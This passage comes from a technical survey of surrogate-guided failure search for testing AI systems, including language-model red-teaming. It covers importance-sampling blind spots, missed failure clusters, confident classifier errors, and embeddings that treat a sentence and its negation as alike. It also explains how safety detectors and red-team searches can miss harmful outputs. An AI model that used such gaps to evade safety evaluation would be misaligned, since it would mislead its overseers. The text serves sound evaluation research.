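The version that found the most failures had an error of 22%. Adding exploration to the other two rules lowered the share of tests that failed from 44% to 30%, but it cut the error from 25% to 4%. Exploration alone was nearly as accurate as all three rules together but found few failures.

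Moss and colleagues then tested a neural network that detects runways in camera images, part of a system for an autonomous cargo aircraft. The search varied the angle of approach and the distance to the runway. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, compared with about 6 expected misses in 999 ordinary approaches. The 333 exploration queries could cover these two inputs with a grid of about 18 by 18 points, but the same share of exploration would leave far larger gaps if there were more inputs.

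### How an estimate can hide a missed region

Most tests in a guided search are deliberately unusual, so the share that fail says little about ordinary use. The usual correction is importance sampling, which counts each failure in proportion to how common it is in operation and how heavily the search favoured it:

P̂ = (1/n) Σ c(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here P̂ is the estimated failure probability, n is the number of tests, and c(xᵢ) is 1 if test i failed and 0 if it passed. The probability of condition xᵢ is p(xᵢ) in ordinary use and q(xᵢ) in the search. If the search picks a condition 100 times as often as it occurs in ordinary use, a failure there is given a weight of 1/100. The estimate is right on average if q is above zero wherever the system can fail. A wrong surrogate then affects only how much the estimate varies from one search to the next.

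That variation can be enormous. Suppose a system has two kinds of failure:

- The search knows about one kind, which has a probability of 10^-5 in ordinary use, and spends half its tests there.
- The other kind fills a region with a probability of 10^-3. The system always fails there, but the surrogate ranks the region so low that the search samples it with probability 10^-7.

The true failure probability is 0.00101. In 10,000 tests, the expected number that land in the second failure region is 0.001, so the search misses that region 99.9% of the time. About 5,000 tests land in the first failure region. Each has a weight of 10^-5/0.5, or 2 × 10^-5, which gives an estimate of 10^-5 with a standard error of 10^-7. The red team would report one failure in 100,000 uses, with a standard error of about 1%, when the true rate is about 100 times higher.

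The formula is still correct on average because in one search out of 1,000, a test lands in the second region and receives a weight of 10,000, which raises the estimate to about 1. The true standard error is about 0.03, or 300,000 times the reported one. The red team can't detect this because it calculates the standard error from the same tests, none of which landed in the second region.

How much the surrogate must underrate a region before the search misses it depends on how the search uses the predictions. Uesato and colleagues sampled conditions in proportion to p(x)√f(x), which they proved gives the least variable estimate if f is correct. The square root reduces the effect of errors, so if the predictor underrates a region by a factor of 10,000 relative to the rest, the search samples it only 100 times less often. To reduce a region's share of samples from 10^-3 to 10^-7, the predictor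 would have to underrate it by a factor of about 100 million. But if the search always runs the condition with the highest predicted risk of failure in a batch of 10,000, even a small underestimate can keep a region from ever being chosen.

Uesato and colleagues checked their estimates against failure rates measured with 5 million random driving episodes and 20 million humanoid ones. To be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time, the guided estimate needed 750 driving tests and 15,000 humanoid tests, while random testing needed 11,000 and 510,000. The guided estimate also needed far fewer tests than random testing when the error limit was tighter or looser. Uesato and colleagues take this accuracy as evidence that the search sampled all the failures, because missing some would have made the estimates erratic. It is good evidence against a very large blind spot, but a search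 that missed 60% of the failure probability would still estimate 40% of the true rate, which is within a factor of three.

For systems that always respond the same way to the same input, Moss and colleagues calculate the failure probability from the surrogate. They lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the inputs and add up the operational probability of every point where the surrogate predicts a failure. Their estimate for the runway detector was 0.0058. If the surrogate wrongly predicts that an untested region is safe, that region adds nothing to the total, and no weighting can correct this. On three artificial problems with known answers, the estimates were within 1% of the truth after 999 tests. The runway detector estimate can't be checked this way because the detector's true failure rate is unknown.

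### Drawing some tests from ordinary use

The search can guard against a missed region by drawing a fixed share of its tests from the ordinary distribution p, whatever the surrogate predicts. With a share of 10%, the sampling probability becomes

q′(x) = 0.9 q(x) + 0.1 p(x)

The sampling probability never falls below a tenth of p(x), so no weight can exceed 10. In the example, the second region's sampling probability rises from 10^-7 to about 10^-4.

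| After 10,000 tests | Search alone | With 10% ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected tests in the missed region | 0.001 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 0.1% | 63% |
| Estimate if there are none | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Estimate after one | about 1 | about 0.001 |

The search still finds about 4,500 failures of the first kind, compared with 5,000 otherwise, and the standard error of that part of the estimate rises by only about 10%. Bull's theorem on random queries uses the same idea, but with queries spread evenly over the space. Here the random queries follow ordinary use, so they are most likely to reveal the failures that users would meet most often.

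The red team still has a 37% chance of missing the region and reporting a failure rate of 10^-5. It can at least report the 1,000 ordinary tests separately. If none of them failed, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, which is a much weaker claim than the 10^-5 estimate. Running 10,000 ordinary tests with no search would have hit the region about 10 times, so for this region the surrogate made the testing less effective than random testing.

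Ordinary tests are unlikely to find rarer failures. If the missed region had a probability of 10^-5, 1,000 such tests would have a 1% chance of hitting it.

Uesato and colleagues suggest a version of this remedy that runs random testing alongside the guided search. If random testing finds at least several failures, the team uses the random estimate, and otherwise it uses the guided one. This never takes more than twice as long as random testing alone. But the added random tests would rarely have changed the result in their tasks. At the budgets where the guided estimate became reliable, random testing of a typical agent would find an average of 0.75 failures in driving and 0.14 for the humanoid. Combining all the tests in one weighted estimate makes better use of the random ones, because even a single unexpected failure then affects the estimate.

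### Failures that SimFusion missed

Few studies later run the tests that their method skipped, but *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) did so for a sample. SimFusion tests driving software with two simulators, a slow one that models sensors and vehicle physics in detail and a fast one that simplifies the car's motion and gives the software the true positions of other road users.

The researchers first ran 592 scenarios in both simulators and trained a classifier to predict whether the two would agree on a pass or a failure. A genetic search, which mutates and recombines promising scenarios, then generated new ones. If the classifier's estimated probability of agreement was above 80%, the scenario ran only in the fast simulator. Otherwise it ran in the slow one.

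The missed failures come from scenarios where the classifier predicted that the simulators would agree and the fast simulator then reported a pass. Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of these scenarios in the slow simulator, where 20% failed in a study of emergency braking for a pedestrian and 16% failed in a study of highway lane changes. They don't state how many scenarios they sampled.

The percentages show that a model that needs little compute can be wrong about a large share of the cases it clears. If the classifier's probabilities had been accurate, fewer than 20% of all the scenarios it sent to the fast simulator would have produced a disagreement. The percentages don't measure a failure predictor's errors, though, because no surrogate had predicted that these scenarios were safe.

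The published counts allow a rough comparison of the failures SimFusion found and missed. Over six runs of the braking study, it generated 2,458 scenarios and ran 1,447 of them in the slow simulator during the search. It found 1,481 failures, and it missed about 200 if all of the other 1,011 scenarios passed in the fast simulator and 20% of them were missed failures. A search that used only the slow simulator for the same length of time found 457. In the lane-change study, SimFusion found 263 failures and missed about 60 by the same calculation, while the slow simulator alone found 97.

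By count, SimFusion was well worth using. It found about three times as many failures as the slow simulator alone and missed perhaps an eighth to a fifth of the failures among its own scenarios. But the failures it missed all disappear when the simulation is simplified. In the braking study, the software has to detect the pedestrian with a laser scanner in the slow simulator, while the fast one supplies the pedestrian's position, so SimFusion is especially likely to miss detection failures. In the initial scenarios, the fast simulator reproduced only 11% of the failures that the slow one found for the braking and cut-in software, and 25% for the lane-change software.

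### More failures but fewer kinds

Sorokin and colleagues also compared SimFusion with a conventional surrogate, which predicted how close each scenario would come to a failure. The search skipped the slow simulator if the predicted value, plus or minus a margin of error, lay entirely on one side of the failure threshold. The margin came from the surrogate's average error on a validation set, so it was the same for every scenario, including those unlike anything in the training data.

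The researchers pooled the failures from all the methods and grouped them into clusters of similar behaviour. The table shows how many failures each method found per run and what share of the clusters those failures covered. In the cut-in study, another car pulls into the lane ahead.

| Study and method | Failures per run | Clusters reached |
|---|---|---|
| Braking, slow simulator only | 76 | 60% |
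| Braking, surrogate | 164 | 11% |
| Braking, SimFusion | 247 | 94% |
| Cut-in, slow simulator only | 129 | 83% |
| Cut-in, surrogate | 88 | 17% |
| Cut-in, SimFusion | 177 | 100% |
| Lane change, slow simulator only | 16 | 77% |
| Lane change, surrogate | 37 | 55% |
| Lane change, SimFusion | 44 | 88% |

In the braking study, the surrogate more than doubled the number of failures found but reached less than a fifth as many clusters. All the methods used the same genetic search, so the difference comes from how they evaluated the scenarios. This is strong evidence that a surrogate can increase the number of failures found while missing most kinds of failure. The table may still overstate every method's coverage, because a kind of failure that none of them found forms no cluster.

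The surrogate also had the best score in the braking study on a second diversity measure, which rewards an even spread of failures across clusters. It scored 91%, compared with 43% for SimFusion. A team that relied on this measure would have preferred the surrogate, even though a search can score well by spreading its failures evenly over a few clusters while missing all the others.

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, designed a search to avoid this problem. It combines a few tests of an expensive target system with many tests of a cheap stand-in, such as a simulator. A surrogate fitted to the target's results predicts the failure score of n scenarios near a candidate. The search then adjusts the average prediction using the stand-in:

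μ = (1/n) Σ (ŷᵢ − βsᵢ) + (β/k) Σ sⱼ

Here ŷᵢ is the surrogate's prediction for a nearby scenario and sᵢ is the stand-in's score for it. The second sum covers k further scenarios scored only by the stand-in. The coefficient β depends on how strongly the two sets of scores are correlated. If they are uncorrelated, β is zero and the stand-in has no influence. The adjustment reduces noise in the estimate but, as Parashar and colleagues acknowledge, does not correct a bias in the surrogate.

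A second part of the method protects against blind spots. It groups the tested scenarios into clusters and prioritizes candidates that lie far from all clusters or between them. The search chooses candidates with high predicted failure scores only after this step.

The method found up to twice as many failures as random sampling and other searches. When it was used to test how well a four-legged robot follows speed commands, about 60% of the method's tests exceeded the failure threshold, compared with 50% for a search based on a Gaussian process. About 20% of the method's tests revealed severe failures, while the Gaussian process search found none. These percentages are rough because each method had only 30 tests and two runs.

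On a vehicle-detection system, 24% of the full method's tests found failures. Removing the exploration and the rules that keep each batch of tests varied raised this to 32%, but the share of tests that found severe failures fell from 3% to 1%, and the failures were closer together. On the same task, information from the stand-in raised the surrogate's recall of failures from 18% to 49%, so the surrogate still missed about half of them.

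The exploration rule also needs a useful measure of distance between scenarios, just as a Gaussian process needs a suitable kernel.

### Surrogates in unfamiliar conditions

Blind spots are most likely where the surrogate has little relevant data, and two recent studies measured surrogate accuracy in such conditions. Xu and colleagues trained a surrogate on every step in an agent's training log, not just the starting condition and final result. Given a new starting condition, it simulates several possible episodes inside a neural network and calculates how likely they are to end in failure.

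With 50 simulator tests, the best version found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 for the humanoid and 12.2 in steering. The best competing surrogates found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and steering and at most four for the humanoid. A failure counted as new if its starting condition did not match that of any failure in the training log.

Xu and colleagues' surrogate ranked failures above passes much less reliably on parking spaces that were absent from its training data. They measured how often it gave a randomly chosen failing condition a higher score than a randomly chosen passing one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The surrogate did so 82% of the time on familiar parking conditions but 63% on unseen spaces. A standard neural network trained only on passes and failures fell from 68% to 43%. On the unseen spaces, this network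 tended to rank failures below passes, so a search that followed its scores there would probably do worse than a random one.

A more accurate surrogate can also narrow a search. In the steering task, a genetic search that started from known failures produced about 37 failures in 50 tests, a rate of 74%, but 33 were exact repeats of failures in the log. The remaining four or so usually belonged to a single cluster of behaviour. When the same surrogate ranked 3,000 fresh starting conditions, the search found 12.2 new failures from 4.8 clusters. Xu and colleagues suggest that the accurate surrogate kept the genetic search close to the known failures, while the errors of weaker surrogates helped it move away. A report that counted every failed test would hide how few new failures the genetic search found.

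Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (*Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, 2026) reused one surrogate on drone missions for which it had no training data. They trained a neural network on 2,716 simulated flights along one straight path, each with a different layout of two obstacles. The network predicted how close the drone would come to an obstacle, and they counted a distance below 1.5 metres as critical. For each new mission, they selected one segment of the route and rotated and shifted it to match the original path, so the network could evaluate obstacles placed around that segment.

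The search found 375 critical layouts in 900 tests (42%), compared with only about 10% of the random layouts in the training data. The two figures come from different missions, so the comparison is approximate, but the gain is clearly large.

The predictions were much less accurate than on the original path, with a root-mean-square error of 0.50 metres on the validation flights and 0.71, 1.35 and 1.46 metres on the three new missions. The error was lowest where the drone crossed the obstacle area once and highest where it crossed three times. The network had learned from flights with a single crossing, so it could not account for a drone that came back and passed near an obstacle on another part of its route. The flight paths also varied little. Compared with three other test generators, the search produced the most varied obstacle layouts on all three missions but ranked third or last for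 variety in the drone's path. Shrinah and colleagues think the obstacles' restricted placement and small size may explain the similar paths better than the surrogate does.

The errors were measured only on layouts that the search had selected because the surrogate predicted a small distance. In 452 of the 900 tests, the drone completed the mission without coming within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, and another 73 tests ran out of time. The search discarded new layouts with a predicted distance above 1.5 metres without simulating them, so the tests show how often the surrogate raised a false alarm, but not how often it rejected a dangerous layout. If the errors among the rejected layouts were similar, the surrogate could predict 2.5 metres for a layout that would bring the drone within 1.1 metres of an obstacle.

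## Confident errors and why stated uncertainty does not reveal them

An image classifier trained on photographs of black dogs and of white or brown cats may learn to rely on colour, which separates the two groups perfectly, and ignore whiskers and nose shape. If it does, it will call a white dog a cat with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to explain "unknown unknowns", which are errors a model makes with high confidence, as distinct from "known unknowns", which it makes with low confidence.

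Checking the classifier's least confident predictions would find known unknowns but would miss the white dog. The training set contained no light-coloured dogs, so nothing in it contradicted the colour rule. A red team's surrogate can develop the same fault, because the search chooses the surrogate's training data and skips inputs that the surrogate rates as harmless.

A variable missing from the data can have the same effect. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a model that predicts from online activity whether students will pass a mathematics course. Most past students already knew some mathematics, which the data didn't record, so those who spent little time on the videos tended to pass. The model therefore confidently predicts that a struggling student who watches few videos will pass, so the teacher doesn't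 step in and the student fails.

### Searching for a classifier's confident errors

Lakkaraju and colleagues designed a two-stage search for these errors that needs only the classifier's labels and confidence scores. They pick a class for which false positives are harmful, such as "cat", and collect the inputs that the classifier assigns to it with confidence above 65%. An oracle, usually a person, can reveal the true labels of a limited number of these inputs.

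1. It divides the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores. Each group has a short description, such as the presence of certain patches in an image. The algorithm repeatedly picks the description that covers the most ungrouped inputs relative to a cost, which is lower when a group's members are alike and differ from other groups.
2. A bandit algorithm, which divides a limited number of tries among options with unknown payoffs, decides which group to query next. It starts with one random input from each group, then chooses the group with the highest average reward plus an uncertainty bonus.

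A confident error earns a reward of 1, and each query carries a penalty of up to 0.2. A group's exploration bonus shrinks as the search queries that group more, as in an upper confidence bound. Because each query removes an input from its group, older results become less informative. Once the search has queried half of a group, its first results there count about half as much as its latest.

In the main image test, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained classifiers only on images of black dogs and non-black cats. They also removed subgroups from two sets of sentences about films, and trained a classifier on electronics reviews and tested it on book reviews. The budget was always 20% of the inputs in the search space.

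The grouping concentrated the errors. The entropy of their distribution across groups was 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. For example, an even spread over 16 groups has an entropy of 4 bits, and a 35% reduction would leave 2.6 bits, the same as an even spread over about six groups.

Given the same groups, the bandit had lower regret than the other allocation rules on three of the four datasets. The full method also beat random querying, querying the least confident predictions, and querying the inputs farthest from the training data. In one run on the images, it often queried groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were absent from the training data, and rarely queried a group of white cats.

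The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters. Otherwise, as Lakkaraju and colleagues say, no algorithm could do better than a blind search. The 65% threshold is also low. A perfectly calibrated classifier is wrong on 35% of the predictions it makes with 65% confidence, so some of these errors do not indicate overconfidence.

A red team could apply the same two stages to its surrogate by treating "harmless" as the class where errors matter most and using the target and scorer as the oracle. But the surrogate may rate nearly the whole pool as harmless. In a pool of a million prompts, a budget of 20% would then be close to 200,000 queries, ten times as many as Lee and colleagues used.

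### Paying people to find confident errors

An earlier study, *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011), used people instead of an algorithm to choose the inputs. It tested two classifiers that screened web pages for advertisers, one for hate speech and one for adult content. Less than 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech. If a classifier is right 95% of the time on each class, a random check has to cover about 20,000 pages to find one hate speech page that the classifier passed as benign.

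Attenberg and colleagues paid online workers one cent for every five pages they submitted and up to 50 cents for each page the classifier got wrong. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier flagged, because these were easier to find. They then set a separate task for objectionable pages the classifier rated benign.

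For comparison, other people checked a random sample with equal numbers of pages from each band of confidence. They found errors in 16% of pages for the adult-content classifier and 9% for the hate-speech classifier. The paid workers found errors in over 25% and 27% of their submissions, respectively. In a quarter of the errors the workers found, the classifier had rated the page benign with 100% confidence.

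A new model trained on the workers' errors classified other pages from the same set well but did poorly on the errors from the random sample. This suggests that the workers had found whole kinds of pages that the classifier handled badly, and that most errors in the random sample involved other kinds.

The comparison of error rates is less clear than it looks. Workers saw the classifier's answer before deciding whether to submit a page, so the 27% leaves out pages they tried and dropped. The finding about confidence is better supported, because querying uncertain pages could not have revealed errors made at 100% confidence.

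### More errors or more kinds of error

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, criticized the bandit's reward because it is the same for a near-duplicate of a known error as for the first error in a new blind spot. The reward also doesn't depend on how well the errors show the extent of a blind spot, or on whether they lie where inputs are common or rare. Once the bandit finds a group with many errors, it tends to keep querying that group.

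Their alternative rewards a set of errors for covering the inputs around them:

U = Σ c(x) max sim(x, q)

The sum is over every input x in the search space, c(x) is the classifier's confidence in its prediction for x, and the maximum is over all confident errors q found so far. The similarity sim(x, q) is 1 when x and q are identical and falls toward 0 as they get farther apart.

Suppose one blind spot contains six inputs and another contains four. The classifier's confidence is 0.9 on all of them, similarity is 0.9 within each blind spot, and similarity between the two is zero. The first error found in the larger blind spot adds 0.9 × (1 + 5 × 0.9) = 4.95. A second error there adds only 0.09, while a first error in the smaller blind spot adds 3.33. The bandit's reward would be the same for all three errors, apart from query costs.

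Finding the best set is computationally intractable, so Bansal and Weld query the input with the highest expected gain at each step. They estimate the chance of an error from the classifier's confidence and update this estimate with the results from similar inputs. The table compares their method with the bandit and with a greedy search that is given the locations of all the errors in advance.

| Dataset | Gain in coverage over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's coverage |
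|---|---|---|
| Subjective or objective sentences | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentiment | 43% | 59% |
| Product reviews | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs | 46% | 48% |

Bansal and Weld point out that the bandit was not designed to maximize coverage, so its lower score is unsurprising. It scored even lower than querying the least confident predictions. The first errors each method found illustrate the difference better. On the cats and dogs data, three of the first five errors the bandit found were similar-looking tabbies, while the coverage-based search found a more varied set.

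The measure gives more weight to common inputs, which is a drawback for a red team because a rare failure with few neighbours counts for little even if it is severe. The measure also needs a good similarity function. Bansal and Weld compared text by individual words and images by raw pixels, so two photographs of the same kind of animal in different poses could count as unrelated.

### Neural networks far from their training data

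Biased data explain why a model gets the white dog wrong, but the model's design determines how confident it is on unfamiliar inputs. Many neural networks use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that scaling up almost any input far enough brings such a classifier's confidence arbitrarily close to 100%.

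A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions and is linear within each. An input that moves outward along a straight line from the origin eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, the gap between the highest class score and the others grows in proportion to the distance. With two classes, confidence equals 1/(1 + e^(−gap)). A gap of 0.5 gives 62% confidence, and ten times farther out, the gap is about 5 and confidence is 99.3%.

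The theorem applies directly to a surrogate that is a ReLU network predicting pass or fail from unbounded inputs. If the prediction converges to "pass" in some direction, every sufficiently distant input in that direction looks safe. But many inputs are bounded, such as pixel values and text embeddings scaled to a fixed length, and the theorem guarantees nothing about them either way.

Hein and colleagues therefore also measured confidence on ordinary images. These results concern image classifiers, so they are only an analogy for surrogates. The table gives the average confidence of a network trained on ten kinds of object. The last column shows the effect of also training the network to have low confidence on noise images, including noise adjusted to maximize its confidence.

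| Images | Standard training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New images of the ten objects | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 80% | 26% |
| Noise | 83% | 10% |
| Noise adjusted to raise confidence | 100% | 11% |
| Photographs of other objects | 76% | 76% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 74% | 75% |

The remedy worked on images very unlike the training set but not on photographs of unfamiliar things. A missed class of failures in a prompt pool may well resemble those photographs, since its prompts are ordinary sentences and only their effect on the target is unusual. Training on artificial outliers is still common, according to *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence* (2026). *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, lecture notes by Valdenegro-Toro (2026), also shows that a network trained on handwritten digits assigns very low uncertainty to some pictures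 of clothing, even with a method designed to measure uncertainty.

### How a Gaussian process becomes confidently wrong

A standard Gaussian process's predictions return to the prior far from every tried input, so distance alone cannot make the surrogate more certain. Its confident errors come from a prior that already rules out failure, a length scale so long that distant inputs count as similar, or an embedding that places failing and harmless inputs close together.

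A low prior mean is most damaging when the prior standard deviation is also low, and both can happen when failures are rare. Suppose 50 random starting queries return only harmless scores, as they often would in the Bloom pool of Lee and colleagues. If those scores average −0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1 and show no pattern, maximum likelihood sets the prior mean to about −0.9 and the prior standard deviation to about 0.1. The predicted score for an input unlike any of the 50 is then about nine standard deviations below a failure threshold of 0.

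*A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction* (2026), a study of classifying chatbot responses, reports that closeness to the average embedding of safe responses was a weak signal of safety, sometimes pointed the wrong way, and did worse than simple features of style. Adding a reference set for comparison improved the ranking, but an unlabelled set helped only to the extent that it contained unsafe responses. Similarly, a surrogate fitted only to harmless scores has no harmful examples for comparison.

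The next table shows how much more a single harmless score rules out when the length scale is longer. The predictions use a Matérn kernel of smoothness 5/2, a prior mean of −0.9 and a prior standard deviation of 0.6. One noise-free query has returned −0.9, and the predictions are for an untested input one unit away from the queried one.

| Length scale | Standard deviation at the untested input | Predicted probability of failure |
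|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 4% |
| 5 | 0.15 | about 10^-9 |
| 10 | 0.08 | about 10^-31 |

Several recent papers study how surrogates acquire a bad length scale. Johnson, Ben-Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *On the Brittleness of Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Gaussian Process Hyperparameter Optimization*, find that people often wrongly assume Gaussian processes are very robust to overfitting. When the assumptions behind maximum likelihood fail, the fitted surrogate may generalize poorly. According to *Rethinking Trust Region Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions* (2026), fitting many length scales to little data often yields extreme values and poorly calibrated uncertainty.

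*Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2025) also describes a numerical problem in which the gradient used to adjust the length scale can vanish in high dimensions, leaving the length scale at its starting value. A prior that favours long length scales avoids this, and *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reports that longer scales have shown great potential in practice, even for high-dimensional tasks.

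Whether a length scale is long depends on the number of dimensions. *Understanding High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* discusses a prior with an expected length scale of about 15. In a 1,000-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, two random points are typically about 13 apart, and the Matérn kernel gives them a correlation of 0.61. In 20 dimensions, they are about 1.8 apart and the correlation is 0.99, so a single query would remove about 84% of the standard deviation at a typical point in the cube. A setting that helps an optimizer in one problem could therefore hide most of the pool in another.

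### Two prompts that look alike to the surrogate

Even a well-chosen length scale can't help if the embedding discards the difference that matters. Consider two prompts:

- "I am not allergic to penicillin. Which antibiotic treats strep throat?"
- "I am allergic to penicillin. Which antibiotic treats strep throat?"

Suppose the target recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for both prompts. The scorer gives the first reply −0.9 and would give the second 0.8. Suppose the prompts' embeddings have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.95, where 1 means they point in the same direction. With the prior from the table and a length scale of 2, the harmless score for the first prompt cuts the standard deviation at the second to 0.12. The surrogate gives the second prompt a failure probability of about 4 × 10^-14. An unrelated prompt with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the first still has a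 failure probability of 0.4% under the surrogate, so the search will try it long before the dangerous one.

A similarity of 0.95 is realistic for a sentence and its negation. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models placed the sentence closer to its negation than to the paraphrase, and the ninth placed it equally close to both. Similarities to the negation ranged from 0.93 to 0.97.

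Cao then tested ten models on a large set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. When people rated two sentences between 0.6 and 0.8, the models placed the first sentence closer to its own negation than to the second sentence in 52% of cases. For pairs rated above 0.8, this still happened in about 23%. High similarity between a sentence and its negation is reasonable for a search engine, because the two share a topic, but it is a problem when the same embedding is used to predict safety. Cao didn't test surrogates, but a Gaussian process that compares these embeddings would also treat a sentence and its negation as similar.

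The embedding may still contain the missing information. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that in models that embed images and text together, adding "not" changed a text embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction, but the information was lost when the model computed similarity. Cao improved the handling of negation without retraining the models by giving more weight to the dimensions that reflect it. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) instead retrains the embedding model on examples from a language model.

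A kernel with a separate length scale for each dimension, like that of Lee and colleagues, could learn such weights from the failure scores. The search would first have to query similar prompts with and without a negation and find that their scores differ. But once it has scored one, the surrogate's confidence in that score discourages querying the other.

### Failures that the prompt alone does not determine

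Some failures depend as much on the target model as on the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested 6,000 prompts on seven language models. Of these, 509 drew a harmful response from at least one model, but only 18 drew one from all seven. On 43 prompts, all three models from Google's Gemma family failed and no other model did. A surrogate fitted to the other four models' scores would have been trained only on harmless results for those 43 prompts, all of them correct for the models that produced them.

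A predictor can err by relying on surface patterns even when it has information from inside the target. *False Sense of Security* (2025) examined classifiers that detect malicious prompts from a language model's internal activations. The classifiers relied on superficial patterns and did poorly on data unlike their training set. Malicious prompts and cleaned-up versions of them had similar activations despite their different meanings, but the same language models classified prompts very accurately when asked directly. The finding concerns detectors, but it is consistent with a result from Lee and colleagues, whose surrogate did far better on the OPT-66B pool when they gave it another model's ratings.

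Embeddings of responses may be more informative. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safe and unsafe responses to the same prompt tended to occupy different regions of the embedding space, sometimes forming clearly separate clusters. A surrogate can use these embeddings to learn from past queries, but it has to choose each new prompt before there is a response to embed.

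### Ensembles

Tempering raises the uncertainty of a single surrogate, while an ensemble adds uncertainty where its models disagree. An ensemble might help a Gaussian process because, as *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity* (2026) explains, the usual practice of fitting one set of kernel parameters and ignoring the uncertainty about them can make predictions overconfident. One alternative averages over many plausible parameter values, and another combines surrogates with different kernels. *ORTHOBO* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that both can make a search more robust.

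Neither guarantees that the search will find what it has missed. Averaging over parameters did not help on the two-bump function of Wang and de Freitas. Some ensembles weight each kernel by how well it predicts the observed scores. A kernel that would predict an untested region accurately gains no weight for that, and may lose weight if its predictions are slightly worse in the tested regions.

The ensemble's members also have to differ in the right way, and *Ensemble Distributionally Robust Bayesian Optimisation* (2026) calls their distinctness vital. The variance of an ensemble's prediction is the average variance of its members plus the variance of their means. Suppose five surrogates predict scores between −0.92 and −0.88 for a failing input, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. The ensemble's standard deviation is still about 0.1. If four predict −0.9 and a fifth, using a different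 embedding, predicts 0.2, the ensemble's mean rises to −0.68 and its standard deviation to 0.45, so a failure is only 1.5 standard deviations away. Five kernels that all use the same embedding of the penicillin prompts would probably disagree less.

Deep ensembles apply the idea to neural networks by training several on the same data from different random starting weights. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) includes them among its surrogates for choosing robot tests. Evidence about their uncertainty estimates comes mostly from uses other than test selection. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that deep ensembles rarely match Gaussian processes outside the training data, and that using more than ten networks brought no appreciable improvement.

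*On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (Jordahn, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) found that ensembles of Bayesian networks, which represent uncertainty about their own weights, did better than large ordinary ensembles on unfamiliar data but worse on familiar data. If surrogates behave the same way, a red team using the more elaborate Bayesian ensembles would get fewer correct predictions near known failures but better warnings elsewhere.

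### Distance-aware models

A distance-aware model lowers its confidence when an input lies far from the training data. A Gaussian process does this, with distance defined by its kernel, and researchers have tried to add this property to neural networks. Two recent studies of other kinds of model show that distance is an imperfect guide.

*Exactness at Inference* (2026) tested predictions for a function with a periodic pattern. In one test, the training data and the pattern together determined the answers to 56.3% of the queries. These queries were farther from the training data than the rest (1.16 on average, compared with 0.82), and the six networks in an ensemble disagreed more about them. A search that explored by distance or disagreement would therefore have favoured queries whose answers were already determined. The ensemble was also wrong on both groups and reported too little uncertainty.

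In *ShiftGuard* (2026), adding a distance score to an image classifier's confidence did not improve the detection of errors. Compared with confidence alone, the combined score did worst among the classifier's more confident predictions. The paper suggests that distance partly repeated what confidence already measured and otherwise added noise. The distance score used a simple distance to the centre of each class, so a better measure might work.

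Any such measure can flag only inputs that are far from tested ones in the chosen representation. The two penicillin prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95, which puts them 0.32 apart, while the unrelated prompt is 1.0 from the tested one. A distance-aware surrogate would be less certain about the unrelated prompt and would leave the dangerous prompt near the bottom of the ranking.

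## Auditing by random sampling of what the search skipped

A surrogate's uncertainty estimates don't reveal the errors it makes with high confidence. To learn what its search missed, a red team therefore has to test some of the inputs the surrogate ranked too low to try. It can draw a random sample of them after the search ends.

Without such a check, finding no failures in part of the pool means little. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that "the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low", particularly when a red team has limited access or resources. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the worst behaviour found in an assessment is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A random sample can't prove there are no failures either, but it can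 put an upper bound on how many there are likely to be.

Lawyers already use this kind of check, called an elusion test, when a predictive model sorts the documents in a lawsuit. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation*, a guide from the professional association ACEDS, describes the test as a random sample of the documents that nobody plans to review or hand over. The share of relevant documents in the sample approximates the share among all such documents.

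Social media companies face the same problem. By 2021, Facebook's systems were detecting over 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that this figure didn't show what the systems had missed. It therefore relied on prevalence, which it measured by labelling a sample of the content people had seen (Facebook, 2019).

### The procedure

A red team could apply the idea as follows.

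1. Before the search, save a list of every input in the pool. This fixes the population that the audit will describe.
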